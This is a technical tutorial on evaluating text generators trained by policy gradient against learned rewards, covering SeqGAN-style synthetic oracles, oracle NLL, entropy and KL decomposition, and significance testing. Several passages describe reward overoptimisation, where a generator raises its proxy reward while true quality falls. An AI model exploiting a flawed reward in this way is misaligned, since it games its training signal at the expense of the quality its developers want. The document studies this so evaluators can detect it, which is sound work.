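# Evaluating text generators trained with policy gradients against a learned reward and an oracle quality measure

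## The generator, the learned reward and the measure of quality

A text generator is a program that writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character) at a time. Developers usually train one in two stages. First, the generator learns to predict the next token in a large body of existing text. Then, in many systems, it writes its own texts, a reward function scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring texts more likely. Nobody has a formula for a good poem or a helpful answer, so developers fit the reward function to data. This learned reward, or proxy reward, only approximates what developers want, so a generator's reward can increase without its text getting better.

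Testing this kind of training therefore requires both the learned reward and a measure of quality that was not used in training. Evaluators record both at successive checkpoints, which are copies of the generator saved during training, and compare how the two change.

### Text as a sequence of choices

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, picks an action and receives a reward. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes text generation in these terms. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy (the rule that assigns each action its probability in each state) is the generator itself. Appending the chosen token gives the next state, so the only randomness is in the choice of tokens. The same description fits today's language models, with the user's prompt as the starting state. In the version given in *Baselines and Score Centering in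 Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026), every token receives a reward of zero except the last, which receives the score of the whole response.

A reward given only at the end of a text doesn't show how much each token contributed to it. The simplest algorithms credit every token with the full score. Yu and colleagues instead scored each partial text by completing it several times and averaging the scores of the completed versions. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm behind much of the early work on chatbots, uses a second network to predict the final reward from the text so far.

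### The policy-gradient update

Write $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability that a generator with parameters $\theta$ produces the text $y$, and $R(y)$ for the reward of that text. Training tries to raise the average reward

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y).$$

The sum runs over every possible text, which is far too many to enumerate, so the gradient has to come from samples. The identity $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ makes that possible:

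$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over texts drawn from the generator, so we can estimate it from a batch of samples. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The REINFORCE update, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, takes a small step along the estimated gradient. Later policy-gradient methods build on this update.

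The policy gradient estimator does not differentiate $R$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the reward enters only as a number that weights the step, so the same estimator works with a simulator, a preference model or a rule that checks answers. The method is usable for text only because of this, since tokens are discrete and a word cannot be changed slightly to raise the score. However, the estimate is noisy, and the generator gets information about the reward only from the texts it samples.

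Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average, because probabilities sum to one and so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)]=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=0$. A common baseline for one sample is the mean reward of the other samples for the same prompt. The difference $R-b$ is called the advantage of the text. Han and Hu rewrite the gradient as the covariance between the reward and $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which shows that adding a constant to every reward does not change the gradient. Large systems often sample from a slightly outdated copy of the generator and reweight the samples to compensate. Han and Hu also show that when the software clips those weights, as it commonly does, adding a constant to every reward does change the update.

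Here is one update by hand. A generator must finish "The sky is" with one of three tokens: "loud" (probability 0.2), "blue" (0.5) or "grey" (0.3). The network stores these as logits, raw scores that the softmax function exponentiates and rescales into probabilities. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) derives the change in the logit of token $j$ after the generator has sampled token $c$ with advantage $A$:

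$$\Delta z_j=\eta\,A\,(\mathbb{1}[j=c]-p_j),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $p_j$ the current probability. Suppose the learned reward is 1 for "blue" and 0 for the other two. The average reward is then 0.5, which will do as the baseline. The generator samples "blue", so the advantage is 0.5, and with $\eta=1$ the logits change as follows:

- "blue": $0.5\times(1-0.5)=+0.25$
- "loud": $0.5\times(0-0.2)=-0.10$
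- "grey": $0.5\times(0-0.3)=-0.15$

The changes always sum to zero under this rule. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its change gives 0.181 for "loud", 0.642 for "blue" and 0.258 for "grey". Dividing these by their total of 1.081 gives the new probabilities, 0.17, 0.59 and 0.24. The average learned reward rises from 0.50 to 0.59.

The noise comes from sampling. If the generator had drawn "grey" instead, the advantage would have been −0.5 and the logit of "loud" would have risen by 0.10, even though "loud", like "grey", earns no reward. The updates lower the logit of "loud" only on average over many samples.

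### Likelihood, entropy and KL divergence

The likelihood of a text is the probability that a model assigns to it. If a model gives the first token a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.2, the two-token text has likelihood 0.1. Products like this shrink quickly with length, so researchers report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which here is $-\ln 0.1=2.30$ nats. The nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. A lower NLL means a more probable text. Next-token training minimises the average NLL of the data. A generator trained only this way is the maximum-likelihood baseline, which researchers compare with the reinforcement-learning version.

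Entropy is the average NLL that a model assigns to its own samples, and it measures their variety. The generator above starts with an entropy of 1.03 nats. Three equally likely tokens would give 1.10, and always writing the same word would give zero. The single update towards "blue" lowers the entropy to 0.95.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

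With the updated generator as $P$ and the original as $Q$, the KL divergence is 0.018 nats. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally gives a different number. People who train language models track this divergence to see how far the generator has moved from its starting point. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most systems that train on human preferences also subtract a multiple of it from the reward, to keep the generator close to the text it already writes well. Many systems that train on maths and code have dropped the penalty.

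### Where a learned reward comes from

One source of the learned reward is a discriminator, a classifier that outputs the probability that a text is real. It trains on positive examples from the dataset and negative examples from the generator. SeqGAN uses this probability as the reward and trains the discriminator further as the generator improves, so scores of 0.4 from early and late in training come from different scoring functions.

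Inverse reinforcement learning treats the texts in the dataset as demonstrations by experts who were maximising an unknown reward, and infers a reward that would explain them. *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a text appears in the data with probability proportional to $\exp(R(y))$. Fitting the reward then raises it for real texts and lowers it for generated ones, much as training a discriminator would, but this reward assigns a value to every token and so gives denser feedback. The paper also adds the generator's entropy to its objective. Without this term, the generator would maximise average reward by always producing the single highest-scoring text. With it, maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the generator to the distribution that the reward implies, so the ideal generator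 produces a range of texts.

Today's chatbots mostly rely on a model of human preferences. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick one, and a network learns scores that predict their picks. In the standard Bradley-Terry form, the probability that raters prefer response $i$ to response $j$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)})$, where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the scores. A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95 per cent chance. Adding ten points to every score would leave these predictions unchanged, so a single score means little by itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is policy-gradient training with these scores as the reward.

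These rewards measure different things: resemblance to a corpus, consistency with what writers did, and what a rater would probably choose. Each matches quality only as well as its training data and its fit to that data allow.

### What stands in for the truth

To check a learned reward one needs an oracle, the source that counts as the truth about quality in a given test.

An experimenter can build an oracle by fixing a language model and sampling the training data from it, as Yu and colleagues did. The true distribution is then known exactly. The experimenter can draw any number of samples from a generator and compute their average negative log-likelihood under the oracle (the oracle NLL) without human judgements. Yu and colleagues justify the measure by treating the oracle as a human reader who has learned an accurate model of natural text. This assumes that probable text is good, which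 is doubtful for a generator that repeats a few safe sentences. It also assumes that results on artificial sequences carry over to natural language.

A gold reward model is a fixed preference model, usually larger than the learned reward model, that stands in for human raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses one because human labels are expensive and detecting small effects required many measurements. With a gold model, researchers can score real responses to real prompts at every checkpoint. In the paper's set-up, the gold model also labels the data used to train the learned reward, so its scores are correct by definition. This approach assumes that the relation between the two models resembles the relation between a reward model and people. If both models overrate long answers, for example, they will agree in giving high scores to answers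 that a reader would find padded.

Human raters are the oracle that the other two approximate. Their judgements cover things that no one thought to build into a model, and in many applications the goal is to satisfy them. But people are slow, expensive and inconsistent, so human evaluations tend to cover few checkpoints and few texts. These evaluations also depend on the raters resembling the eventual users. Lambert points out that RLHF already depends on this, since it uses the choices of labellers in a controlled setting as a guide to what users will want.

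### The three questions

With a learned reward and an oracle in hand, an evaluation can ask:

1. Does training raise the learned reward?
2. Does quality rise with it?
3. Did the reward cause the gain?

The sky example shows why a yes to one of these questions is little evidence about the next. Suppose an oracle assigns 0.1 to "loud", 0.6 to "blue" and 0.3 to "grey". We can then compare the sensible learned reward above with a faulty one that gives 1 to "loud" and 0 to everything else. In each case the generator samples the rewarded word and makes one update with a step size of 1.

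| | Start | Reward for "blue" | Reward for "loud" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "loud" | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Probability of "blue" | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Probability of "grey" | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Average learned reward, before and after | | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.20 → 0.40 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| KL divergence from the start (nats) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Oracle NLL (nats; lower is better) | 1.08 | 0.98 | 1.40 |

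The optimiser increases the learned reward in both cases. The faulty reward rises more, but the oracle NLL gets much worse, so someone who watched only the learned reward would pick the wrong run.

To credit the reward for an improvement, an experimenter also has to show that the same procedure without that reward does worse. A generator can score better because it has become more concentrated on what it already favoured, or because it has had more training of any kind. For example, squaring the starting generator's three probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one involves no reward, but it lowers the oracle NLL to 0.86, which is below the value reached with the sensible reward.

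These questions first arose with adversarial text generators, which train against a discriminator. SeqGAN set the pattern for them in 2016. Researchers designed these generators to fix exposure bias, a weakness of maximum likelihood training. A generator trained by maximum likelihood continues real text during training but its own text in use, so its mistakes can accumulate. The researchers claimed that a learned reward would produce better text than next-token prediction, but free-form text had no accepted score for testing this. The discriminator's own score was unsuitable because the discriminator kept changing.

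*Neural Text Generation* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, describes how a discriminator that becomes much stronger than the generator scores almost every sample near zero. In its example, two discriminators rank the same five sentences in the same order. The first gives them scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, while the second gives the three worst sentences scores of 10⁻¹⁰ or less. The second discriminator separates real from fake more sharply, but a generator producing those three sentences gets practically no signal about which of them is less bad. The survey also reports mode collapse, in which the generator concentrates on a few outputs that score well and loses the rest of the distribution.

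Preference models raise the same questions at a far larger scale. The generator now starts as a capable language model, and the learned reward function usually stays fixed during a training run, so a rise in reward is easier to interpret. It is less certain whether quality rises too. Lambert describes even a nearly perfect reward model as at best correlated with how useful the final system is, and uses the term overoptimisation for cases where the learned reward keeps rising while quality falls. Automatic checks are also imperfect measures of quality. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) note in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that rewards for maths usually ignore the intermediate steps, and rewards for code rely on unit tests that can't cover everything.

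The main result of Shang and colleagues also implies that a more accurate reward does not always train a better generator. Under policy gradient, the update to an output's probability grows with both its current probability and its advantage. A mediocre but common output can therefore keep gaining probability for a long time while a better one stays rare. A reward that wrongly scores the mediocre output as bad prevents this. They prove, for a simplified kind of generator, that such an error can make true quality rise faster than training on the true reward would. Other errors do harm or make almost no difference, depending on the generator's starting point and the learning algorithm.

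## Building a test with a known oracle and scoring generators on it

In the SeqGAN test, Yu and colleagues used a neural network with random weights as the oracle. The oracle generates the training data and scores the generators, so the test needs no real text. Later papers on adversarial text generators reused the test and compared their scores with the earlier ones.

### The procedure

The oracle is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running internal state. From that state it computes a probability for every possible next token. Yu and colleagues drew its parameters from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and never trained it. Its tokens are just numbered items, and its "language" is whatever the random parameters happen to favour. The test then runs as follows:

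1. The oracle writes 10,000 sequences of exactly 20 tokens. These are the training set.
2. The generator, another LSTM, learns to predict the next token in these sequences.
3. After some training of the discriminator on its own, policy-gradient updates of the generator alternate with further discriminator training.
4. The finished generator writes 100,000 sequences.
5. The oracle scores each of them, and the average is the oracle NLL.

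Only the last two steps involve the test itself, so any generator that can produce 20-token sequences can take it, however it was trained.

The published code for the oracle, *target_lstm.py*, loads stored parameters instead of drawing new ones, so everyone who runs it with the stored file tests against the same random network. This makes scores from different laboratories easier to compare, but they all measure performance on a single draw of the parameters.

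### Swapping the data and the model

Write $p$ for the oracle's distribution, $q$ for the generator's and $T$ for the sequence length. In this notation, the measure that Yu and colleagues define is

$$\text{oracle NLL}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[-\log p(x_1)-\log p(x_2\mid x_1)-\dots-\log p(x_T\mid x_1,\dots,x_{T-1})\Big].$$

Maximum likelihood training minimises $-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\log q(x)$, which uses the generator $q$ to score data drawn from $p$. The oracle NLL, $-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\log p(x)$, instead uses the oracle $p$ to score the generator's samples. Only the first quantity is available with real text, because $p(x)$ is unknown.

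The oracle NLL penalises a generator for writing text to which the oracle gives low probability, while the data NLL penalises it for leaving out text that the oracle produces. In the earlier example, the oracle continues "The sky is" with "loud" at probability 0.1, "blue" at 0.6 and "grey" at 0.3. A perfect copy of the oracle scores 0.90 nats on both measures. A generator that never writes "loud" but keeps the other two words in proportion has an oracle NLL of 0.74, which looks better than the perfect copy's score. Its data NLL is infinite, because it gives zero probability to a word that does occur. Since a generator can lower its oracle NLL by losing variety, variety needs a separate check.

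Scoring in this direction suits an oracle that stands in for a human judge, who sees what the generator writes but not what it omits. However, it slightly disadvantages the maximum-likelihood baseline, which was trained on the opposite direction.

### The scores of 2016 and their units

Yu and colleagues compared SeqGAN with a generator that wrote tokens at random, the maximum-likelihood baseline, a generator trained with scheduled sampling, and one trained by policy gradient with BLEU as a fixed reward. Scheduled sampling is a variant of next-token training that gradually feeds the generator more of its own tokens in place of the real ones. BLEU measures how many short token sequences a text shares with the training data.

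The oracle NLLs were 10.310 for random tokens, 9.038 for maximum likelihood, 8.985 for scheduled sampling, 8.946 for the BLEU reward and 8.736 for SeqGAN. The BLEU run is the most informative baseline because it uses policy gradient like SeqGAN but with a different reward. It improved on maximum likelihood by 0.092, compared with 0.302 for SeqGAN. So in these runs, switching to reinforcement learning alone does not explain most of SeqGAN's gain.

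What are these numbers in, though? The formula sums over the 20 tokens of a sequence, which suggests nats per sequence. That can't be right, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and a generator picks among them uniformly. At any position, its average cost under the oracle is

$$-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}\log p(v)=\log V+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{uniform}\,\|\,p)\;\ge\;\log V.$$

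*SeqGAN_tensorflow* (ChenChengKuan, 2018), a re-implementation that borrows its oracle from the original code, uses a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. Since $\ln 5000=8.52$, random tokens must have an average negative log-likelihood of at least 8.52 nats each under the oracle, or 170 nats for a sequence of 20. A score of 10.310 is therefore too low to be a sum over the sequence, but it is plausible as an average per token. The loss in *target_lstm.py* is such an average, since it uses natural logarithms and divides by the sequence length times the number of sequences. The published scores are therefore in nats per token, and the formula is missing a factor of $1/T$.

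Every sequence is 20 tokens long, so dividing the total NLL by length doesn't change any ranking. It would matter if lengths varied, because a generator could then lower its total NLL by stopping early.

A per-token NLL is easier to interpret when converted to a perplexity, its exponential, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same average NLL. SeqGAN's 8.736 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6,200, which is more than the 5,000 tokens in the vocabulary. A uniform oracle would have given every token a probability of 1 in 5,000 and any generator a score of 8.52. Both SeqGAN and the maximum-likelihood baseline still put a good deal of probability on tokens that are very unlikely under this oracle. The small training set may be part of the reason, because its 200,000 tokens include each vocabulary item only 40 times on average, which is little data for learning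 how each one depends on its context.

### The 2018 comparison

Shi and colleagues tested their inverse-reinforcement-learning method on the same kind of oracle, with sequences of 20 and 40 tokens. Their table includes two other adversarial generators. RankGAN replaces the discriminator with a model that ranks texts against one another. LeakGAN passes the discriminator's internal features to the generator during generation. The table below combines their figures with the 2016 ones and adds the perplexities.

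| Generator | NLL, length 20 | Perplexity, length 20 | NLL, length 40 | Entry in the 2018 table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 10.310 | 30,000 | – | not listed |
| Maximum likelihood | 9.038 | 8,400 | 10.411 | copied |
| Scheduled sampling | 8.985 | 8,000 | – | not listed |
| Policy gradient with BLEU | 8.946 | 7,700 | – | not listed |
| SeqGAN | 8.736 | 6,200 | 10.310 | copied |
| RankGAN | 8.247 | 3,800 | 9.958 | copied |
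| LeakGAN | 7.038 | 1,100 | 7.197 | copied |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 6.913 | 1,000 | 7.083 | own run |
| The oracle's own samples | 5.750 | 310 | 4.071 | computed on the training set |

The last row was missing in 2016, and it changes the impression the older scores give. Maximum likelihood sits 3.29 nats above the oracle's own samples. SeqGAN closed 9 per cent of that distance, and the method of Shi and colleagues closed 65 per cent. (The 10.310 in the length-40 column is SeqGAN's score there. It happens to equal the random baseline at length 20, which is a trap for anyone copying the table.)

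Scores at the two lengths can't be compared with each other, because the oracle's own samples score so differently at each. Shi and colleagues marked every figure except their own and the last row as taken from the other methods' papers. But the SeqGAN paper has no synthetic test at length 40, so the SeqGAN figure at that length must come from someone else's run.

Copying also introduces mistakes. *Adversarial Sub-sequence for Text Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) likewise took LeakGAN's length-40 score from the published literature, but its table has 7.191 where the 2018 table has 7.197, a harmless difference. A larger discrepancy involves RelGAN, an adversarial generator that avoids policy gradient by using a continuous approximation to the choice of tokens. Chen and colleagues list it at 6.680 for length 20. *Meta-CoTGAN* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2020) builds on RelGAN but reports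 7.69 on the synthetic test, a full nat worse. Different temperature settings, which control how strongly a generator favours its most likely tokens, could explain the gap, but the published scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

### Reading a learning curve

A single final score hides how the generator got there. ChenChengKuan published the record of one whole run, with 10,000 samples scored every five epochs. Selected points are:

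| Phase | Epoch | Oracle NLL (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 0 | 10.20 |
| | 10 | 9.22 |
| | 35 | 9.09 |
| | 115 | 9.10 |
| Adversarial training | 0 | 9.10 |
| | 20 | 8.88 |
| | 40 | 8.72 |
| | 100 | 8.73 |
| | 150 | 8.65 |

The end of pre-training, which papers usually mark with a vertical dashed line, is the first place to look. Here the curve had already been flat for 80 epochs, staying between 9.08 and 9.12, so the later fall of about 0.4 nats is unlikely to be a continuation of ordinary next-token learning. If pre-training had stopped at epoch 10, continuing it would have produced a drop of 0.1, which readers could have wrongly credited to the reward. Yu and colleagues guarded against this by extending the maximum-likelihood curve beyond the dashed line, so that both methods appear at the same epoch.

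The flat stretch also shows that changes of 0.02 or 0.03 between neighbouring checkpoints are noise in this run, as is the difference between epochs 40 and 100.

The horizontal axis can also mislead, because its unit changes when adversarial training begins. A pre-training epoch is a full pass through the 10,000 sequences, or 156 updates in batches of 64. In ChenChengKuan's settings, an adversarial round has one generator update and five rounds of discriminator training, each of three epochs. The right-hand side of the curve therefore covers very few generator updates and a lot of discriminator training.

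A useful plot also has a horizontal reference line at the oracle's own score, which is 5.75 for this test. A generator can score below this line, which people call the floor, by repeating the sequences to which the oracle assigns the highest probability. A curve that drops below the line is therefore a warning sign of repetition, and even one that approaches it from above doesn't show how varied the samples are.

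#### How often to update the discriminator

Yu and colleagues used such curves to study three settings of their algorithm: the number of generator updates in each round (g-steps), the number of fresh batches of generated examples shown to the discriminator (d-steps), and the number of epochs the discriminator trains on each batch ($k$).

When many g-steps were paired with much less discriminator training, the oracle NLL fell quickly at first, but training then became unstable. The proposed explanation is that the generator changes faster than the discriminator can follow, so the discriminator's scores gradually become more misleading. Raising $k$ reduced the instability, and using a single g-step per round made training stable. Using more d-steps gave good stability and better overall performance, because the discriminator then saw many different generated examples against the same real ones.

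The explanation is plausible, but the paper plots only the oracle NLL for these runs, not the discriminator's scores, so readers can't tell whether the reward kept rising after quality stopped improving. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different learned reward, which they trained ten times for each generator update because that ratio gave the best curves.

Too little pre-training causes a different failure. When Yu and colleagues pre-trained for only 20 epochs, adversarial training improved the generator slowly and erratically. The generator's samples were so poor that the discriminator rejected nearly all of them with high confidence, which left little signal to learn from. Shi and colleagues tried 10, 25, 50 and 100 epochs of pre-training and got their best results with 50 epochs for sequences of length 20 but with 10 epochs for length 40, so there is no general rule for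 how much to use.

Each of these tuning choices relied on the oracle NLL, which is also the final measure. Real text has no such oracle, so the scores show what a method can reach when its settings are chosen using the same measure that evaluates it. A baseline score copied from an older paper did not benefit from the same tuning. It would be fairer to choose the settings and stopping point on one oracle and report the score on another.

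### What the significance test covers

Yu and colleagues also ran a t-test on the scores of the generated sequences and reported $p<10^{-6}$ for SeqGAN against every baseline. A t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Suppose the scores of individual sequences have a standard deviation of 1 nat (the paper doesn't give the real value). With 100,000 sequences from each generator, the standard error of the difference is

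$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{100{,}000}+\frac{1}{100{,}000}}=0.0045.$$

SeqGAN's lead of 0.302 over maximum likelihood would be 67 standard errors. Even a lead of 0.03 would pass at $p<10^{-6}$.

The test shows that two particular trained networks have different average scores under this oracle, and more samples can make that conclusion as certain as needed. But the paper's claim is about training methods, and a method can produce a different network on each run because the starting weights, the batch order and the texts sampled during policy gradient training all vary. Each training run is therefore only one observation of the method, however many sequences the trained network generates.

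Chen and colleagues trained their improved version of RelGAN from five random initialisations, and it scored 6.310 ± 0.512 at length 20 and 5.920 ± 0.098 at length 40. If the figures after ± are standard deviations across runs, the five-run average at length 20 has a standard error of 0.23, and its improvement over RelGAN's copied score of 6.680 is only 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be luck. At length 40, the improvement over 6.765 is 19 standard errors, too large to be plausibly due to luck. Both calculations treat the copied baseline as if it had no variation.

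RelGAN trains differently from SeqGAN, so its spread may not carry over, but it suggests how much variation between runs could matter for the smaller gaps in the table. If single runs of SeqGAN and of its baseline each had a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between one run of each would have a standard error of 0.14, and SeqGAN's lead of 0.302 would be about two standard errors. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the lead would be less than half a standard error. The 0.125 by which Shi and colleagues beat LeakGAN is even weaker evidence of a real difference.

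Replications partly support the original finding. ChenChengKuan's run, which used its own generator code and random seed, reproduced both the level of the baseline and the later fall. According to the notes to another re-implementation, *SeqGAN-PyTorch*, the adversarial phase sometimes lowered the NLL very little and sometimes raised it. The original finding is probably real for well-chosen settings but less dependable than a p-value of one in a million suggests.

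Researchers were slow to adopt repeated training runs for the synthetic test. Yin and colleagues averaged six random seeds for their main experiments on real captions, but gave single figures for the synthetic comparison, 7.69 against 8.19 for a rival method. It is better to train every method several times on the same data, average over the samples within each run, and compare the run averages. Repeating this with newly drawn oracles would also show how much the results vary between oracles, which adding seeds on the stored oracle cannot show.

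### What a random LSTM lacks

A generator does well on this test by learning the patterns in a random network's output, which may reveal little about its ability to model language. Human languages have a few very common words and many rare ones, grammar that nests phrases inside phrases, and meaningful sentences of varying length. Drawing the network's parameters from a normal distribution does nothing to build in these properties.

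The LSTM's output layer gives every token a positive probability, so every sequence is possible, and nothing in this "language" corresponds to an ungrammatical sentence or a wrong step in a calculation. An experimenter can therefore measure how probable the generator's texts are but can't count mistakes.

Recent work offers oracles that repair one or another of these defects while keeping exact probabilities.

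*Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) sets the word frequencies in its synthetic languages with the Zipf-Mandelbrot distribution, which gives the $i$-th most common word a weight proportional to $1/(i+\beta)^\alpha$. The values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2.7$ approximate human languages and make the most common word about 270 times as likely as the thousandth. The simplest of these languages draws each word independently. Others add rules, and the most complex match brackets in patterns that no context-free grammar can describe. Each sentence has a beginning and an end marker, so a generator must also learn when to stop.

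Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?*, took frequencies from real text. They counted which token follows which in a large collection of web pages, with a vocabulary of 4,096, and used the counts as a Markov chain, a model in which the next token depends only on the current one. Their oracle is

$$p(b\mid a)=0.9999\,c(b\mid a)+0.0001\,u(b),$$

where $c(b\mid a)$ is the estimated probability that token $b$ follows token $a$, restricted to the 206 likeliest successors of $a$, and $u$ is a fixed distribution over the vocabulary. The second term ensures that an unseen pair of tokens has a small probability and not zero. If $u$ is uniform, such a pair costs about 17.5 nats instead of infinity, and one odd token doesn't ruin the average. Tang and colleagues generated sequences of 1,024 tokens, fifty times as long as SeqGAN's, and reported the NLL explicitly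 per token.

Because every transition probability was known, the generated transitions could also be compared directly with the true ones. Some samplers improved their NLL while moving further from the oracle's transitions, which is a strong argument against ever reporting the oracle NLL alone. This oracle is limited by its short memory. It has the vocabulary statistics of the web but no grammar beyond neighbouring pairs.

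**Grammar.** A probabilistic context-free grammar is a set of rules for expanding symbols into other symbols or words, with a probability for each rule. The probability of a sentence is the sum over all the ways of deriving it:

$$P(y)=\sum_{d\,\in\,\text{derivations of }y}\;\prod_{r\in d}P(r).$$

These grammars produce nested structure and can rule out some sentences. *A Computational Operationalisation of Competing Maturational Theories of Syntactic Development* (2026) extracts a grammar with 1,387 rules and 6,273 words from parsed transcripts of speech to children, and uses it as the oracle in a study of how grammars are learned. This grammar is much closer to a human language than a random LSTM.

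A single impossible sentence makes the average NLL infinite. That study keeps the average finite by computing likelihoods only for sentences that the grammar being evaluated can parse. Such an average should be reported with the share of excluded sentences, because otherwise a model could look good by failing completely on the hard cases.

Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, turn that share into a measure of its own. Their sequence error rate is the probability that a generator $q$ produces a text the oracle $p$ could never produce:

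$$\mathrm{SER}(q)=1-\sum_{y:\,p(y)>0}q(y).$$

On the SeqGAN oracle, the sequence error rate would be zero for every generator, including the random one. On oracles with forbidden sequences, it can give a very different result from likelihood. Feng and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which fill in several tokens at once, and proved that they can reach nearly the best possible perplexity on simple languages in a number of steps that does not grow with text length. For some languages, however, a low sequence error rate requires a number of steps proportional to the length. A generator can therefore be fluent token by token and still get most whole sequences wrong, which the SeqGAN test cannot detect.

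When a language has few enough strings, or a simple enough structure, a test can compare whole distributions instead of averages. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) uses bracket languages, simple patterns and data formats with between 3 and 2,000 valid strings. It computes the exact target distribution and compares it with the distribution of 10,000 samples per configuration. This detects both impossible outputs and missing ones, which the oracle NLL cannot do, but it only works for languages far smaller than natural languages.

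A large language model is pre-trained on much of the web, so a test based on English would partly measure what the model learned in pre-training. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by sampling strings from invented hierarchical grammars. It varies the rules and the symbols, using digits in some versions and Latin letters in others, to check whether the results depend on a particular language.

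*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reuses the random-network idea to produce training data, not to score generators. It draws a new randomly wired recurrent system for every training sequence and pre-trains a language model on the results. But if a fresh random language takes so little compute to create that it can be used once and discarded, there is little reason for a generator's score to depend on one stored set of parameters from 2016.

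## Checking that better oracle scores are not just lost variety

A generator can lower its oracle NLL by producing better sequences or by repeating a few to which the oracle assigns very high probability. An evaluator needs both the oracle NLL and the generator's entropy to tell these apart.

### Splitting the score into entropy and divergence

Let $p$ be the oracle's distribution over sequences and $q$ the generator's. Adding and subtracting $\log q(x)$ inside the average gives

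$$-\sum_x q(x)\log p(x)=\underbrace{-\sum_x q(x)\log q(x)}_{H(q)}+\underbrace{\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

The oracle NLL is the generator's entropy plus its KL divergence from the oracle. Only a fall in the KL divergence means the generator has come closer to the oracle.

Take an oracle with three possible sequences, of probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and four generators:

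| Generator | Probabilities | Oracle NLL | Entropy | KL from the oracle | Data NLL | Oracle NLL + data NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.030 | 1.030 | 0 | 1.030 | 2.059 |
| Sharpened | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.887 | 0.802 | 0.085 | 1.122 | 2.009 |
| Collapsed | 1, 0, 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | infinite | infinite |
| Reversed | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.305 | 1.030 | 0.275 | 1.305 | 2.609 |

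The collapsed generator, which always emits the first sequence, has the best oracle NLL of the four and the worst KL divergence. The sharpened generator also beats the perfect copy on oracle NLL because its entropy is 0.228 nats lower, which more than offsets its KL divergence of 0.085. The reversed generator is as varied as the oracle, so its poor score comes entirely from assigning the wrong probabilities to sequences.

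The KL divergence is easy to estimate from samples. A generator that produces text token by token also computes the probability of each sequence, so the evaluator can average $\log q(x)-\log p(x)$ over the same samples that give the oracle NLL. Both logarithms must be in the same units (per token or per sequence), and $q$ must be the distribution the samples came from, including any change of sampling temperature. The comparison tables of 2016 and 2018 list no entropies, so they don't rule out the possibility that SeqGAN's lead of 0.302 nats over maximum likelihood comes entirely from a loss of variety.

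KL divergence in this direction is still a weak test of variety. Suppose a generator never writes the sequences that make up half of the oracle's probability mass, and keeps the oracle's relative probabilities for the rest. The probability of each remaining sequence doubles, so the divergence is $\ln 2=0.693$ nats per sequence. Over 20 tokens that is 0.035 nats per token, barely above the noise between neighbouring checkpoints in ChenChengKuan's run. The same generator's data NLL is infinite, which is a reason to report both.

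### Why the sum of the two scores fails

It is tempting to add the oracle NLL and the data NLL and rank generators by the total, since one measures quality and the other measures coverage. But the last column of the table shows the sharpened generator at 2.009 and the perfect copy at 2.059. Expanding the sum shows what goes wrong:

$$\text{oracle NLL}+\text{data NLL}=H(p)+H(q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

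The total still includes the generator's entropy. Slightly sharpening a perfect copy reduces its entropy in proportion to the change, while both divergences grow only with the square of the change. A little sharpening therefore always lowers the total, unless the oracle makes every sequence equally likely. In the three-sequence example, the lowest possible total is 2.001, at probabilities of about 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12. Subtracting the generator's entropy from the oracle NLL avoids this problem, because the result is zero for a perfect copy and positive for any other generator.

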